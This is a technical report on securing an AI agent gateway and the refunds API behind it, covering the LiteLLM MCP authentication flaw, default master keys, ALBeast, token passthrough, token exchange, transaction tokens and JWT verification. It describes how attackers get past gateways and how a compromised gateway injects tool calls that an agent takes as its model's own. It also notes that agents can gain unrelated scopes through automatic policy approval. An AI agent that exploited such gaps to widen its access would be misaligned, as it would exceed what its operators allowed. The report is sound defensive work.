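About ten weeks passed between the fix and the first attack that Wiz saw, so a company that updated promptly was safe from that attack. A company that waited for the official record was a day late, and one that waited for CISA's list ran the flawed version for more than four months after the fix. Official warnings lag because somebody has to notice an attack and report it. On 9 July, two days after honeypots recorded the first attempts, CISA's note in MITRE's record still listed the exploitation status as "none". Wiz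 warns that attackers often study a fix in open-source code and exploit the flaw before it has a catalogue number. A check at the service can help even before anyone has found the flaw, when an update can't.

### Why the fix depends on the upstream server

LiteLLM's developers restricted the fallback instead of removing it, since removing it would have cut off callers with a genuine token for an upstream server. Since version 1.84.0, according to Corgea's analysis of the code, the gateway allows the fallback only if it can identify which servers the request is for and all of them are configured to use OAuth. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

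LiteLLM's *MCP OAuth Passthrough* documentation says that the gateway doesn't decode a forwarded token or check its audience and scopes. Only the upstream server validates it, so if a caller makes up a token, the gateway passes it on and the server rejects it. An empty identity at the gateway does little harm here, because the server doesn't rely on the gateway to know who is calling.

When a server instead expects a fixed key or a password, LiteLLM builds the upstream request with a credential from its own configuration. The server receives the gateway's genuine key whether the caller was an employee or a stranger, so verifying the key reveals nothing about the caller. No later check can make up for the gateway letting the wrong caller through, so the gateway has to stop the request.

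If the shop's gateway ran the flawed version and reached the refunds API with a stored key, a stranger with a made-up token could request a refund on order 8812, and the API would receive a valid request from the gateway. The gateway would again be a confused deputy, this time for a stranger instead of Ben. If the API instead required a token that names Ana, the gateway would have no such token to send.

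For any gateway, a better test than whether a server uses OAuth is whose credential reaches the service. If the credential is the gateway's, the gateway must refuse every caller it can't identify. This can happen even with OAuth, which has a variant called client credentials, where a program obtains a token in its own name and no user takes part. When a gateway uses this variant to reach an upstream server, the token belongs to the gateway, just as a stored key does. As Corgea describes the fix, it checked only whether a server used OAuth, which would include this variant. LiteLLM's current documentation excludes the variant and says that the old setting no longer lets a request with a token skip LiteLLM's own check.

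LiteLLM now has two modes for forwarding a caller's token. In the first, the caller must also present a credential for the gateway, which records who made each call and applies its usual limits. In the second, the gateway requires no credential, so the upstream server makes the only check. According to LiteLLM's documentation, the gateway then can't identify callers, record their spending or limit one caller without limiting them all. The second mode is deliberate, but it still belongs on the list of ways past the gateway's check. For refunds, the shop should prefer the first mode, because it keeps both checks and the gateway's log.

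A gateway can also admit the wrong request even if its code has no errors. In a replay attack, an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. aiAuthZ guards against this by accepting each message's one-time number only once. But if a company runs several copies of the gateway and each keeps its own list of used numbers, one copy can accept a message that another has already accepted. Kodathala warns that such a system would accept replays while its operators believed it was rejecting them. Sharing one list among all the copies fixes this, but operators couldn't tell from the gateway's normal behaviour that the shared list was missing.

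### Gateways with the default key

The figures on exposed LiteLLM gateways that often appear alongside the flaw measure weak or missing authentication, not the flaw itself. According to Expert Insights, Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly accessible LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, the administrator's password that comes with the software and is printed in its public documentation. Of those, 191 (6.2% of all gateways scanned) required no authentication at all, and the other 103 required a key but accepted the default.

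Updating a gateway doesn't fix a default key. A gateway running version 1.84.0 is free of CVE-2026-59822, but it still lets strangers in if it uses the default key. Even gateways with strong keys were open to the flaw until their owners updated them. The scan doesn't show how many gateways ran a flawed version, and it covers only gateways exposed to the internet. Default keys may be more common on gateways inside company networks, where people tend to worry less, but nobody has counted those.

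The flaw gave a caller access to MCP tools but not to the gateway's administration, while the master key makes its holder an administrator. In versions before 1.82.0, an administrator could run any program inside the gateway because of another flaw, which the developers fixed in February. An attacker can therefore use an unchanged default key to take over the gateway. The refunds team may not run the gateway, but it can ask the people who do whether they have changed the key.

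### Requests that imitate the gateway

If the refunds API accepts whatever name is in the field the gateway fills in, any program that can connect to the API can impersonate Ana. The gateway can prevent this by signing the field, but then the API has to check that the signature is valid and comes from the shop's own gateway.

In 2024 it emerged that many applications might be leaving out the second check. The Application Load Balancer from Amazon Web Services (AWS) spreads incoming requests over several servers. It can also log users in and pass their details to the application in a signed token, which puts it in the same position as an agent gateway. (Google's access proxy signs a header for the same purpose.) The application verifies the signature with a public key it fetches from AWS.

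All the load balancers in an AWS region publish their keys in the same place, so a valid signature proves only that some AWS load balancer signed the token. Any AWS customer can set one up. The token also names the load balancer that signed it, but developers have to make the application check that the name matches its own load balancer.

The security company Miggo reported the problem to AWS in April 2024 and made it public that August under the name ALBeast. Miggo described applications that didn't check which load balancer had signed a token, and applications that accepted traffic that hadn't come through their own load balancer. An attacker could use their own load balancer to get a signed token, then send it directly to an application with both gaps. Miggo estimated that 15,000 of the 371,000 load balancers it had identified, about 4%, might have such an application behind them. That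 figure is an estimate of possible exposure and not a count of attacks, since it's hard to see from outside whether an application checks which load balancer signed a token.

AWS objected to calling this a bypass of its load balancer. The technique worked only if an attacker could already connect directly to a customer's application and the application failed to authenticate the request properly, so AWS attributed the problem to customers' configuration. AWS also thought far fewer customers were affected than Miggo had estimated.

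AWS was right that the error was in the applications. Its load balancer signed tokens as designed, and no change to the signature would have helped an application that didn't check who the signer was. But AWS added the explicit instruction to check the signer only after Miggo's report. Before that, a developer could follow the documentation, verify the signature, and believe that was enough. Whoever was to blame, the owner of an exposed application has to fix the problem there.

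In its documentation, AWS now tells developers to verify the signature and confirm that the token names the load balancer they expect. It also recommends network rules that let the application receive traffic only from that load balancer. Either measure would stop the attack Miggo described. Using both keeps the application protected if somebody later loosens the network rules or drops the check on the token's load balancer when rewriting the code.

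A company that rents its agent gateway from a vendor should also check whether the signature identifies the company's own gateway or only the vendor's product. Network rules need the same check, because if the refunds API admits every address that belongs to the vendor, it also admits the vendor's other customers.

### A gateway under an attacker's control

A compromised gateway is the hardest case for the service because its requests still come from the right address, with the right certificate and a genuine credential.

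Microsoft describes how attackers took control of a LiteLLM gateway, most likely through two known flaws other than CVE-2026-59822. They collected the keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and the login for its database. They used that login to copy more keys, including those the gateway had issued to its callers. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and set up a way to regain access.

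A thief can use the stolen keys from another machine, bypassing the gateway even after the company has repaired it. Replacing the keys before removing the attackers' changes to the gateway doesn't help. In another of Microsoft's cases, attackers altered RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model, so that it sent them each new provider key when someone entered it. A company should therefore rebuild a compromised gateway from a clean copy before giving it new credentials.

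An attacker can compromise a gateway by tampering with its software before companies install it. Attackers did this to LiteLLM's package in March, and users downloaded the bad versions about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available, according to figures Kodathala cites. Those companies would have installed the attackers' code themselves, as an ordinary update.

Agents are also at risk if the gateway carries the traffic between them and their language models, because whoever controls the gateway can change the models' answers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports a demonstration in which a compromised gateway inserted its own tool calls, which the agent received as if the model had chosen them. Such a call may use a tool on the agent's own machine without passing through the gateway.

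Microsoft advises companies to treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", among the systems whose compromise endangers all the others. This means restricting who can reach the administration pages, keeping keys in a dedicated vault instead of the gateway's settings, and giving each team its own key. Wiz recommends protecting every service connected through MCP as though it were directly exposed to the internet, because an attacker who takes over the gateway can reach all of them.

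For the refunds API, that means preparing for refund requests from the gateway in the names of real employees. The intruder can use genuine tokens for anyone whose agent works through the gateway, so verifying tokens won't stop these requests, but the API's own limits still apply. Suppose fifty support employees use agents, and the API allows €600 in agent refunds per employee per day. The intruder could take at most €30,000 a day, and only on orders that qualify for a refund. If the gateway instead used a single service account without limits, the intruder could refund every eligible order.

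A loss of €30,000 a day is still serious, and the limits mainly allow more time to notice it. The API can raise an alarm when total refunds are far above a normal day's, since an intruder using all fifty names can push up the total while staying within each employee's limit. On the gateway, Microsoft recommends watching for unexpected programs started by the gateway's process, especially if they also read stored credentials.

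### Match the controls to the classes

The refunds team can choose from four main controls: network rules, mutual TLS, token verification and per-record decisions. Per-record decisions compare a refund with the order and with the limits on Ana and her agent. The table assumes each control works as intended.

| Class of bypass | Network rules | Mutual TLS | Token verification | Per-record decisions |
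|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the gateway | Stop machines that have no permission to connect; miss a bad program on a permitted machine | Stops callers that lack an accepted certificate and its private key | Stops callers without a valid token for this API, once the API no longer accepts old keys | Limit what a caller with a valid token can do |
| Wrongly admitted by the gateway | No effect, since the request comes from the gateway | No effect, for the same reason | Stops the request if the API requires a token for the person behind it; no effect if the gateway's own credential is enough | Stop refunds beyond that person's limits; if the API sees only the gateway, they can apply only rules about the order |
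| Imitating the gateway | Stop it if only the shop's own gateway can connect | Stops it unless the attacker has the gateway's private key | Stops invented names and tokens from another signer, if the API checks who signed | Limit the loss to what the person named in the request may do |
| From a gateway under an attacker's control | No effect on requests from the gateway; can stop stolen keys from working elsewhere | No effect on requests from the gateway | Limits the attacker to people whose tokens the gateway can obtain | Hold each refund to the limits for that person and order |

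## Choose the credential that reaches the service

Token verification and per-record decisions can only use what arrives with the request. If the refunds API receives nothing but the gateway's own key, it can't hold Ana to her region, however carefully it checks the key. The gateway could send any of six things:

- a plain header with Ana's name
- the key of a service account that all callers share
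- the agent's token, unchanged
- one token that is valid at several services
- a statement about Ana that the gateway signs
- a new token that the authorisation server issues for the refunds API

The possible credentials differ in what the API can verify, what a thief can do with a stolen copy, and what someone investigating a refund later can learn from the API's log.

### A plain header or a shared key

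The gateway can add a header such as `X-User: ana` to the request. Any program that can connect to the API could write the same header without stealing a credential, and the API can verify only where the connection came from. Genuine and forged refunds both appear in the log under "ana". A gateway that uses such headers must at least delete any copies that callers send, or Ana's agent could add one with her manager's name, but this doesn't protect against requests that bypass the gateway.

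A service account's key is better, because the API can verify that the caller holds it. This keeps out the test machine. But whoever steals the key can do everything the account may do until the company replaces it. The API's log also shows the same account, `agent-gateway`, for every refund. To find out who refunded order 8812, an auditor has to search the gateway's log for a request with the same order number and time, and an intruder who controlled the gateway could have changed that log.

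Some older systems accept only a fixed key. The company can still give the gateway its own account and cap refunds from that account at the highest amount any agent may refund. If that amount is €200, the API enforces the agent's limit but not the restriction to Ana's region.

### The agent's token, unchanged

The gateway holds a signed token that names Ana and her agent. If the gateway forwards it to show the API who is behind the request, the API will reject the token if it checks the audience, because the token is meant for the gateway. The refunds team would have to turn off that check or let the API accept tokens meant for the gateway.

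If the gateway also forwards Ana's token to a parcel-tracking service, anyone who takes over that service can collect the tokens it receives and use them to request refunds.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this practice, which it calls token passthrough. An MCP server may accept only tokens that are valid for that server, and may not forward any others. The July 2026 release also requires clients to name the intended server when they request a token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That helps only if the authorisation server acts on the name, so the receiving server must still check the token's audience.

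In its security guidance, Model Context Protocol gives these reasons for the ban:

- **Skipped controls.** A client that can use its token directly at the upstream service avoids the gateway's traffic limits and request checks.
- **Misleading logs.** The gateway may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the upstream log can attribute a request to somebody other than the gateway that sent it.
- **Spread of a break-in.** If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can reach the others.
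- **Help for thieves.** A gateway that forwards tokens without checking them gives the holder of a stolen token a convenient way to extract data.
- **Later changes.** A gateway that only relays requests today may need its own controls tomorrow, and separate audiences make those easier to add.

The spread of a break-in is the most serious of these for the shop, because it can happen without any mistake at the gateway. The first reason also matters, because Ana's agent has a tool for running code. If the refunds API accepted the agent's token, that code could call the API directly.

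### One token for several services

A company can make the audience check pass by having the authorisation server list several audiences in one token. The token exchange standard (Jones et al.) permits this, but requesting such a token means requesting every listed scope at every listed service. If the agent needs to read orders and create refunds, a token with the scopes `read` and `create` for both services also lets it create orders and read refunds. With ten services and five scopes, the token would carry fifty rights.

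Scope names that belong to one service, such as `refunds:create`, remove the unwanted combinations, but they don't stop the parcel service from reusing a token that lists the refunds API as an audience. LiteLLM's documentation recommends exchanging a token rather than widening its audience to make a service accept it. A shared audience is easier to justify for two services that run on the same machines under the same team, since an attacker who takes over one probably already controls the other.

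### A token that was meant for the upstream service

LiteLLM also uses "passthrough" for a case other than the one MCP forbids. When an upstream server runs its own login, the token LiteLLM forwards has that server as its audience, and the server verifies the token.

If the client sends a token for another service, the upstream server returns a 401 and LiteLLM passes the error back. LiteLLM describes this as the correct outcome, because the gateway hasn't turned access to one service into access to another. A separate mode handles such tokens by exchanging each one at the company's identity provider and forwarding only the new token.

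LiteLLM applies a similar safeguard when an agent asks several servers at once for their lists of tools. The request can carry only one ordinary `Authorization` header. If more than one server would receive the token in that header, LiteLLM withholds it, and the client has to supply a separate token for each server.

MCP's rule against forwarding other tokens, read literally, might also cover this case, since the gateway presents itself to agents as an MCP server. Most of the reasons for the rule don't apply, because the token reaches only the service it names. However, the agent holds a credential that works without the gateway. That matters little for a note-taking service that employees also use directly, but this approach would be a poor choice for the refunds API unless the API accepts connections only from the gateway.

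### A statement signed by the gateway

Google's Identity-Aware Proxy logs people in before they reach a company's application. According to Google Cloud's *Securing your app with signed headers*, the proxy adds plain headers with the person's email address and user ID, and another header with a signed JSON Web Token. Google warns that an attacker who gets around the proxy can forge the plain headers, and tells developers to take the identity from the signed token instead.

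The signed token lists Google's proxy as issuer, the person as subject and one application as audience. It lasts at most ten minutes, plus a minute's allowance for clock differences. In the ALBeast case, applications had to check which load balancer had signed a token. Checking the audience serves a similar purpose here, because a token for another customer's application has a different audience, so the application will reject it.

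Google lists three risks that the signed header covers:

1. Somebody turns the proxy off by accident.
2. Somebody misconfigures a firewall.
3. Somebody inside the same cloud project reaches the application without authorisation.

In each listed case, the request hasn't passed through a working proxy, so it has no valid signature. The signature would be valid if the proxy admitted the wrong person or an attacker controlled the proxy, but the list includes neither case. Google Cloud therefore describes signed headers as secondary protection in case someone bypasses the proxy.

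On some Google services, automatic health checks, which test whether an application is running, don't go through the proxy and have no signed header. The application must still answer them, so Google advises giving them a separate address that exposes nothing sensitive. The refunds team should add any such address to its list of routes.

The shop's gateway could sign a similar statement for the refunds API. A thief who copied one could use it for only a few minutes and at only one service, and the log would show Ana's name, backed by the gateway's signature. The claims that Google describes identify a person but not an agent acting for them, so the shop would have to add the agent before the API could apply the €200 limit. Signing is fast because the gateway doesn't have to contact another system. But the gateway has to hold the signing key, which makes a break-in there much more damaging.

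### A token exchanged for the refunds API

In token exchange, the gateway sends the agent's token to the authorisation server and receives a new one for the refunds API. The request looks like this, with line breaks added and the web encoding removed:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.shop.example
Authorization: Basic YWdlbnQtZ2F0ZXdheTo...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
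&subject_token=eyJhbGciOi...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=refunds-api
&scope=refunds:create
```

The `Authorization` line identifies the gateway. The `subject_token` is the token the agent sent, and the last two lines name the service and the kind of action. The authorisation server checks the gateway's identity and the agent's token, applies its own policy and issues the new token.

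The agent's token can itself come from an earlier exchange, as it does in the deployment that Kumar and colleagues describe. Ana logs in to the agent application, which trades her login token for one that the gateway accepts. The claims then change in two steps:

| Claim | Token from Ana's login | Token the agent sends to the gateway | Token the gateway sends to the refunds API |
|---|---|---|---|
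| `sub` | `ana` | `ana` | `ana` |
| `act` | none | `support-agent` | `support-agent` |
| `client_id` | `support-agent` | `support-agent` | `agent-gateway` |
| `aud` | `support-agent` | `agent-gateway` | `refunds-api` |
| `scope` | `orders:read refunds:create` | `orders:read refunds:create` | `refunds:create` |
| Lifetime | One hour | One hour | Ten minutes |

Ana remains the subject of every token, and the agent appears as the actor from the first exchange on. The last token works only at the refunds API and only for creating refunds. If someone steals it from the API's memory, they can't use it at the parcel service. The API can log Ana, her agent and the gateway from one signed token, without relying on the gateway's log.

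In the first exchange, the authorisation server has to check that the login token's audience is the agent application, because the gateway is only the destination of the new token. Kumar and colleagues say that checking for the gateway instead is the most common misconfiguration.

The second exchange can lose track of the agent. Jones and colleagues let a token record a chain of actors, with the current one on the outside. In their example, a service that exchanges a token it has received becomes the current actor, and the service that called it moves one level down. An authorisation server that followed this pattern would give the refunds API:

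```
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-gateway",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The standard requires recipients to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are for information only, so the refunds API couldn't use the inner name to apply the €200 limit. The shop should configure its authorisation server to keep the agent as the actor and record the gateway in `client_id`, as in the table.

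The new token can also leave out the agent's name. The standard has an optional `actor_token` field for a token that identifies the acting party, and one of its worked examples treats a request without that field as impersonation, so the new token names only the user. Kumar and colleagues' sign-on system, however, adds the agent's name during the exchange. The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to name both parties, so the refunds team should check a real token from its own system before relying on the `act` claim.

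Jones and colleagues let each company decide whether the caller must prove its identity to the authorisation server, but they warn that without this proof, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others, so the shop should require it. They also define an optional claim, `may_act`, that names who may act for the subject, so the authorisation server can refuse an exchange by anybody else.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company revokes the agent's token, a refunds token obtained in exchange for it may keep working until it expires, unless the authorisation server passes the revocation on. This is a good reason to keep exchanged tokens short-lived.

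### Three identity flows in a working gateway

Some requests aren't made on behalf of a person, and some upstream systems don't accept tokens. Kumar and colleagues sort the requests through their gateway into three flows by whose identity reaches the upstream system.

In the first case, a person acts under their own identity. The gateway keeps the person's token, renews it when it expires and uses it for each call. Ana's refund fits this case, with the agent added as actor.

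In the second flow, which is for automation, a program logs in to the gateway with its own service account, and the gateway attaches an upstream key it received in advance. The program can't obtain a token that names a person, because the login methods that produce such tokens require a person's approval. The shop's nightly job for cancelled orders would fit this flow if it used the gateway.

In the third flow, a person makes the request but the upstream system receives a service account's credentials. The gateway first identifies the person, then checks whether that person may use the service account, and only then attaches the account's key. Without that check, everyone who could reach the tool would gain all of the account's rights. Kumar and colleagues think most simple designs fail at this step. They don't count failures to support this, but the mistake is easy to make because a gateway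 without the check works normally for every legitimate user.

For servers that accept tokens, the rule is that the gateway issues the tokens and the server verifies them. A team with a new MCP server doesn't have to build a login system; it registers the server and adds the shared software library. The library checks the token's signature, audience and expiry, and can also look up whether the token is still valid.

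Kumar and colleagues describe tokens that the gateway issues, but when an agent acts for a person, the company's sign-on system puts the agent's name in the token. The choice of which system holds the signing key is important because it determines what happens if an attacker takes over the gateway. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss that case.

### Who signs the token

Suppose the shop has 400 employees, 50 of whom use agents, and an intruder takes over the gateway.

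If the gateway signs the tokens, the intruder can create a valid one for any of the 400 people, including a finance manager who may refund €5,000 and has never used an agent. The intruder can also leave the agent's name out of a token for Ana, so that the API applies her €500 limit instead of the agent's €200. With a copy of the signing key, the intruder can do all this from another machine, and the tokens won't appear in any log until a service receives them.

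If a separate authorisation server signs the tokens, the intruder can only request them. The server can require a valid token from the person's agent with each request, restrict the gateway to `refunds:create` at the refunds API, and keep the agent's name in every token it issues. The intruder can't impersonate the finance manager because none of her tokens pass through the gateway. The server also records each exchange on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

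How much this helps depends on what the gateway stores. If it keeps only the tokens that arrive with requests, the intruder can act for the people whose agents are active, perhaps a dozen at a time and most of the fifty over a day. If it stores everyone's login and renews it silently, as in Kumar and colleagues' first flow, the intruder can get new tokens for everyone with an open session, even those who are away.

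If the company uses a separate authorisation server, it can recover by disabling the gateway's account there. New exchanges stop at once, and the last refunds token expires within ten minutes. If the gateway holds a signing key instead, the company has to find every service that accepts the key and make each one stop accepting it.

Each exchange with the separate authorisation server adds a network trip, and refunds stop if that server is down for long. The gateway can reduce both problems by reusing an exchanged token until it expires, as LiteLLM does, so ten refunds by Ana's agent within ten minutes need only one exchange. The authorisation server's key remains a single point of failure, but the company already has to protect it, and a signing key in the gateway would be a second key to protect.

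The user could also sign the grant that gives an agent its permissions. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes this for agents that work for a private person. In its example, a traveller signs a grant with a $5,000 budget for a coordinating agent, which then grants $1,500 of that to an agent that books flights. The airline's service can verify the whole chain of grants and refuse it if any step widens the permission. A compromised gateway couldn't raise the amount, because it has neither the traveller's key nor the agents' keys.

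The proposal requires more of each service, which must know every user's public key in advance and decide what counts as a narrower permission in its own field. The service must also check online to detect that someone has withdrawn a grant. The proposal suits a company less well than a private person, because Ana's signature would prove what she granted to her agent but not what the company lets her grant. The refunds API would still need the company's record of her €500 limit.

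### Transaction tokens

The exchanged token in Ana's case permits refunds in general. It isn't limited to order 8812 or €140, so for ten minutes the gateway could use it to refund a different order. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on a token for a single transaction. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes the design.

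The gateway sends the agent's access token and the details of the request to a transaction token service, which returns a signed token that lasts minutes or less. For Ana's refund, it might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "txn": "t-58c1-0093",
  "req_wl": "agent-gateway",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "tctx": { "order": "8812",
            "amount": "140.00",
            "currency": "EUR" },
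  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

The `txn` claim identifies the transaction, `req_wl` identifies the program that asked for the token, and `tctx` holds the details that must not change. The gateway sends the token to the refunds API in a separate header. If the API then calls a payment service, it passes on the same token, so the payment service can confirm that the amount is still €140.

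Passing this token on unchanged doesn't break the ban on passthrough, because its audience is the company's whole trust domain, the group of systems under one set of security rules. Every service in the chain is therefore an intended recipient. A thief inside that domain could present the token again, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't resist replay. The damage is smaller than with an ordinary token that many services accept, because a service that checks the details will accept this one only for the same refund of the same order. Services can also record transaction numbers and refuse repeats, provided that all copies of a service share their records.

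A transaction token doesn't prove who is presenting it, and the draft forbids using it to authenticate a caller. The API needs another way to confirm that the connection comes from the gateway.

The design separates the signer from the gateway, but a company's settings can undo that benefit. The token service must not issue a token with a wider scope than the incoming one. However, if the company allows it, a program with no incoming token may describe the user in a statement it signs itself, or even in an unsigned one. If the shop allowed the gateway to do this, an intruder in the gateway could request a token for anyone. The shop should therefore make the gateway present the agent's token every time. Even then, the order and amount come from the gateway's request, so an intruder could ask for €200 instead of €140. The signature protects the amount only after the service has issued the token.

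Transaction tokens are not yet a standard. The IETF's OAuth working group had reached consensus on draft 11, dated 30 July 2026, and planned to submit it to the organisation's steering group in December.

The main draft has no fixed place for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension in which the user stays in `sub` and the token service copies the `act` claim unchanged from the access token. That would preserve `support-agent` for the €200 limit. When several agents work on one task, another claim, `agentic_ctx`, records which agent started it, which one is acting now and how many steps lie between them. The proposal is an individual draft, not a working-group document, and its May version has an expiry date of 23 November 2026, so a company should look for a newer version before building on it. *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice*, a deployment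 guide that Raut began in July, is also an individual draft.

Ordinary token exchange also handles chains of agents poorly. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to manage several. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors, and proposes six ways to do it. Ana's case has only one agent, so the shop can use token exchange now. If her agent started passing work to other agents, the shop would have to set its own rules for the chain and check that its products followed them.

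### Which credential to use

For each credential, the table assumes that the refunds API makes every check the credential allows.

| What the gateway sends | What the API can verify | What a thief gains | What the API's log shows | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain header | Nothing about Ana | No theft needed: anyone who can connect can use any name | Whatever name the request contained | For troubleshooting only, never for permissions |
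| Shared service-account key | The caller has the key | All the account's rights until the company replaces the key | The same account for every refund | When the service accepts nothing better, with narrow rights |
| Agent's token for the gateway, unchanged | Ana and her agent, but only if the API accepts a token meant for the gateway | Access to every service that accepts the token, until it expires | Ana and her agent, but not the gateway's part | Never; MCP forbids it |
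| Agent's token for this service, unchanged | The token is for this service, and who obtained it | Access to this service until the token expires | The person and the agent's software, but not the gateway | When an outside service has its own login and direct access does little harm |
| One token for several services | Ana, her agent, and that this service is on the list | Access to all the listed services until the token expires | Ana and her agent, but not which service passed the token on | For services that would fall to an attacker together anyway |
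| Statement signed by the gateway | The gateway vouches for Ana, and for her agent if the shop adds that claim | With one statement, minutes at one service; with the signing key, any name | Ana and her agent, on the gateway's word | When no authorisation server can exchange tokens |
| Token exchanged for this service | The authorisation server issued it for Ana, her agent and this service | The permitted kind of action at this service, for up to ten minutes | Ana, her agent and the gateway | The normal choice for refunds and other actions that can do harm |
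| Transaction token | Ana, the order and the amount; her agent if the shop adds that claim | A repeat of the same transaction for a few minutes | Ana, the gateway, the order, the amount and the transaction number | In addition to proof of the caller, when several services handle one request and the shop's products support the draft |

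## Verify the token at the service

The exchanged token protects the refunds API only if the API checks it properly. If the API checked only that a token was present, it would accept one that anybody had made up. A software library normally does the cryptography, but the refunds team has to configure which tokens the library should accept. Mistakes in those settings can go unnoticed for years because genuine requests still work.

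*RFC 9068* lists the checks that a service must make on a signed access token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds rules about where the token goes and which errors a server returns. The refunds API isn't an MCP server, but these rules are ordinary OAuth practice and suit it too.

### Nine checks in order

The first five lines are settings, and the rest runs on every request.

```
ISSUER   = "auth.shop.example"
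KEYS_URL = "https://auth.shop.example/keys"
AUDIENCE = "refunds-api"
ALGS     = ["RS256"]
LEEWAY   = 30 seconds

verify(request, needed_scope):
  1. take the token from the Authorization header    else 401
  2. header.alg is in ALGS                           else 401
  3. KEYS_URL lists a key with the ID header.kid     else 401
  4. the signature is valid under that key           else 401
  5. claims.iss equals ISSUER                        else 401
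  6. header.typ is "at+jwt" (or the long form,
     "application/at+jwt")                           else 401
  7. AUDIENCE is one of the entries in claims.aud    else 401
  8. now is earlier than claims.exp + LEEWAY         else 401
  9. needed_scope is one of the words in
     claims.scope                                    else 403
  return claims
```

Each step stops something different:

1. A token in a web address ends up in logs, where other people can copy it. MCP allows only the `Authorization` header and requires the token on every request. The API also shouldn't remember that an earlier request passed. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that check permission once, store the result and may then apply it to a different caller.
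2. The token's header names its own signature algorithm, so a forger can pick one. The name `none` means that there is no signature, and Bertocci requires services to refuse it. Other algorithms sign and verify with a single shared secret. A careless library may use the authorisation server's public key as that secret, and anyone can look up a public key.
3. A header can also give a web address for the signing key. An API that followed it would check a forger's signature against the forger's own key. The API therefore gets keys only from the address in its settings and uses the header's key ID, `kid`, to pick one from that list.
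4. The signature check catches forged tokens and genuine ones that somebody has altered, for instance by changing `ana` to a manager's name.
5. The issuer must match exactly. This matters most when one address holds keys for several organisations, as in the ALBeast case.
6. The type separates access tokens from other tokens that the same server signs, such as identity tokens.
7. The audience check refuses tokens meant for another service.
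8. The time check limits how long a stolen token works.
9. The scope check refuses kinds of action that the token doesn't permit.

The API verifies the signature before it reads the claims, because until then anyone could have written them. Bertocci lists the type check first. The order of steps 5 to 8 affects only which fault the API logs when a token has several, not whether the token passes.

Two small coding errors are easy to make here. The first is to search the `aud` claim without checking whether it is a single string or a list. In Python, `"refunds-api" in "refunds-api-test"` is true because `in` matches substrings when it searches a string. The code should turn a single string into a list first, and split the scope into whole words for the same reason. The second is to make the token type check case-sensitive. Bertocci's standard gives the type as `at+jwt`, but its sample token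 has `at+JWT`, so the check would reject the sample.

A missing claim must count as a failure. If the code skips the time check when there is no `exp`, a token without one never expires.

### The refund token and five faulty ones

The refund token's claims appeared near the beginning of this report. Its header is:

```
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "shop-7" }
```

The authorisation server issued the token at 10:00, and it expires at 10:10. The gateway presents it at 10:02 with the request to refund order 8812. The API finds the token in the `Authorization` header, accepts RS256, finds key `shop-7` in the published list and confirms the signature. The issuer is `auth.shop.example`, the type is right, the audience is `refunds-api`, eight minutes remain and the scope is `refunds:create`. All nine checks pass, so the API can rely on the names of Ana and her agent, but it hasn't yet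 checked the order or the €140.

The five tokens below each have one fault that the procedure should catch.

| Faulty token | What is wrong | Refused at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signer | A thief copied the header and claims but signed them with another key | Step 4 | 401, `invalid_token` |
| Wrong audience | The agent sent the token meant for the gateway, with `aud` set to `agent-gateway` | Step 7 | 401, `invalid_token` |
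| Expired | The gateway presents the refund token at 10:15 | Step 8 | 401, `invalid_token` |
| Missing scope | The scope is `refunds:read` | Step 9 | 403, `insufficient_scope` |
| Identity token | The token proves that Ana logged in, and its type is `JWT` | Step 6 | 401, `invalid_token` |

If the thief in the first row had also invented a key ID, the API would have refused the token at step 3.

An identity token identifies the logged-in user to an application, but gives no permission to call an API. Its audience is the application, so step 7 usually refuses it as well. But if the refunds team also runs a web page for supervisors and has registered both the page and the API as `refunds-api`, an identity token from that page has the right issuer and audience. Its signature may also pass, because, as Bertocci notes, the authorisation server may sign identity and access tokens with the same keys.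 Step 9 would still refuse the token for lack of a scope, but only on functions where the team had remembered to require one.

The API puts the error code in a response header:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="invalid_token"

HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="refunds:create"
```

The gateway must distinguish a 401 from a 403. It can respond to a 401 by requesting a fresh token and retrying once, but after a 403, a fresh token with the same rights would fail again. Under MCP, clients that act for a person should request the missing scope and give up after a few attempts.

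This can defeat the purpose of giving an agent a narrow scope. Doyensec's *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026) examines a draft extension for companies that lets company policy approve such requests without asking the user. A model could then obtain any scope the policy allows, even one unrelated to its task. The shop's gateway should return the 403 to the agent application and leave it to a person to approve wider access.

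### When the audience doesn't match

Developers are more tempted to remove the audience check than any other, because it can reject genuine tokens. For example, the authorisation server might set the audience to `https://refunds.shop.example/` while the API expects `https://refunds.shop.example`. Because of the trailing slash, the strings don't match, and every refund fails with a 401.

Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed* traces one such case to a component of the Python SDK for MCP that adds a slash to an address consisting only of a domain name. The developer on duty may then switch off the check. Refunds work again and all the ordinary tests pass, so nothing reminds anyone to switch it back on.

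In the shop, that change would again let requests bypass the gateway, because the token that Ana's agent sends to the gateway passes every check at the refunds API except step 7.

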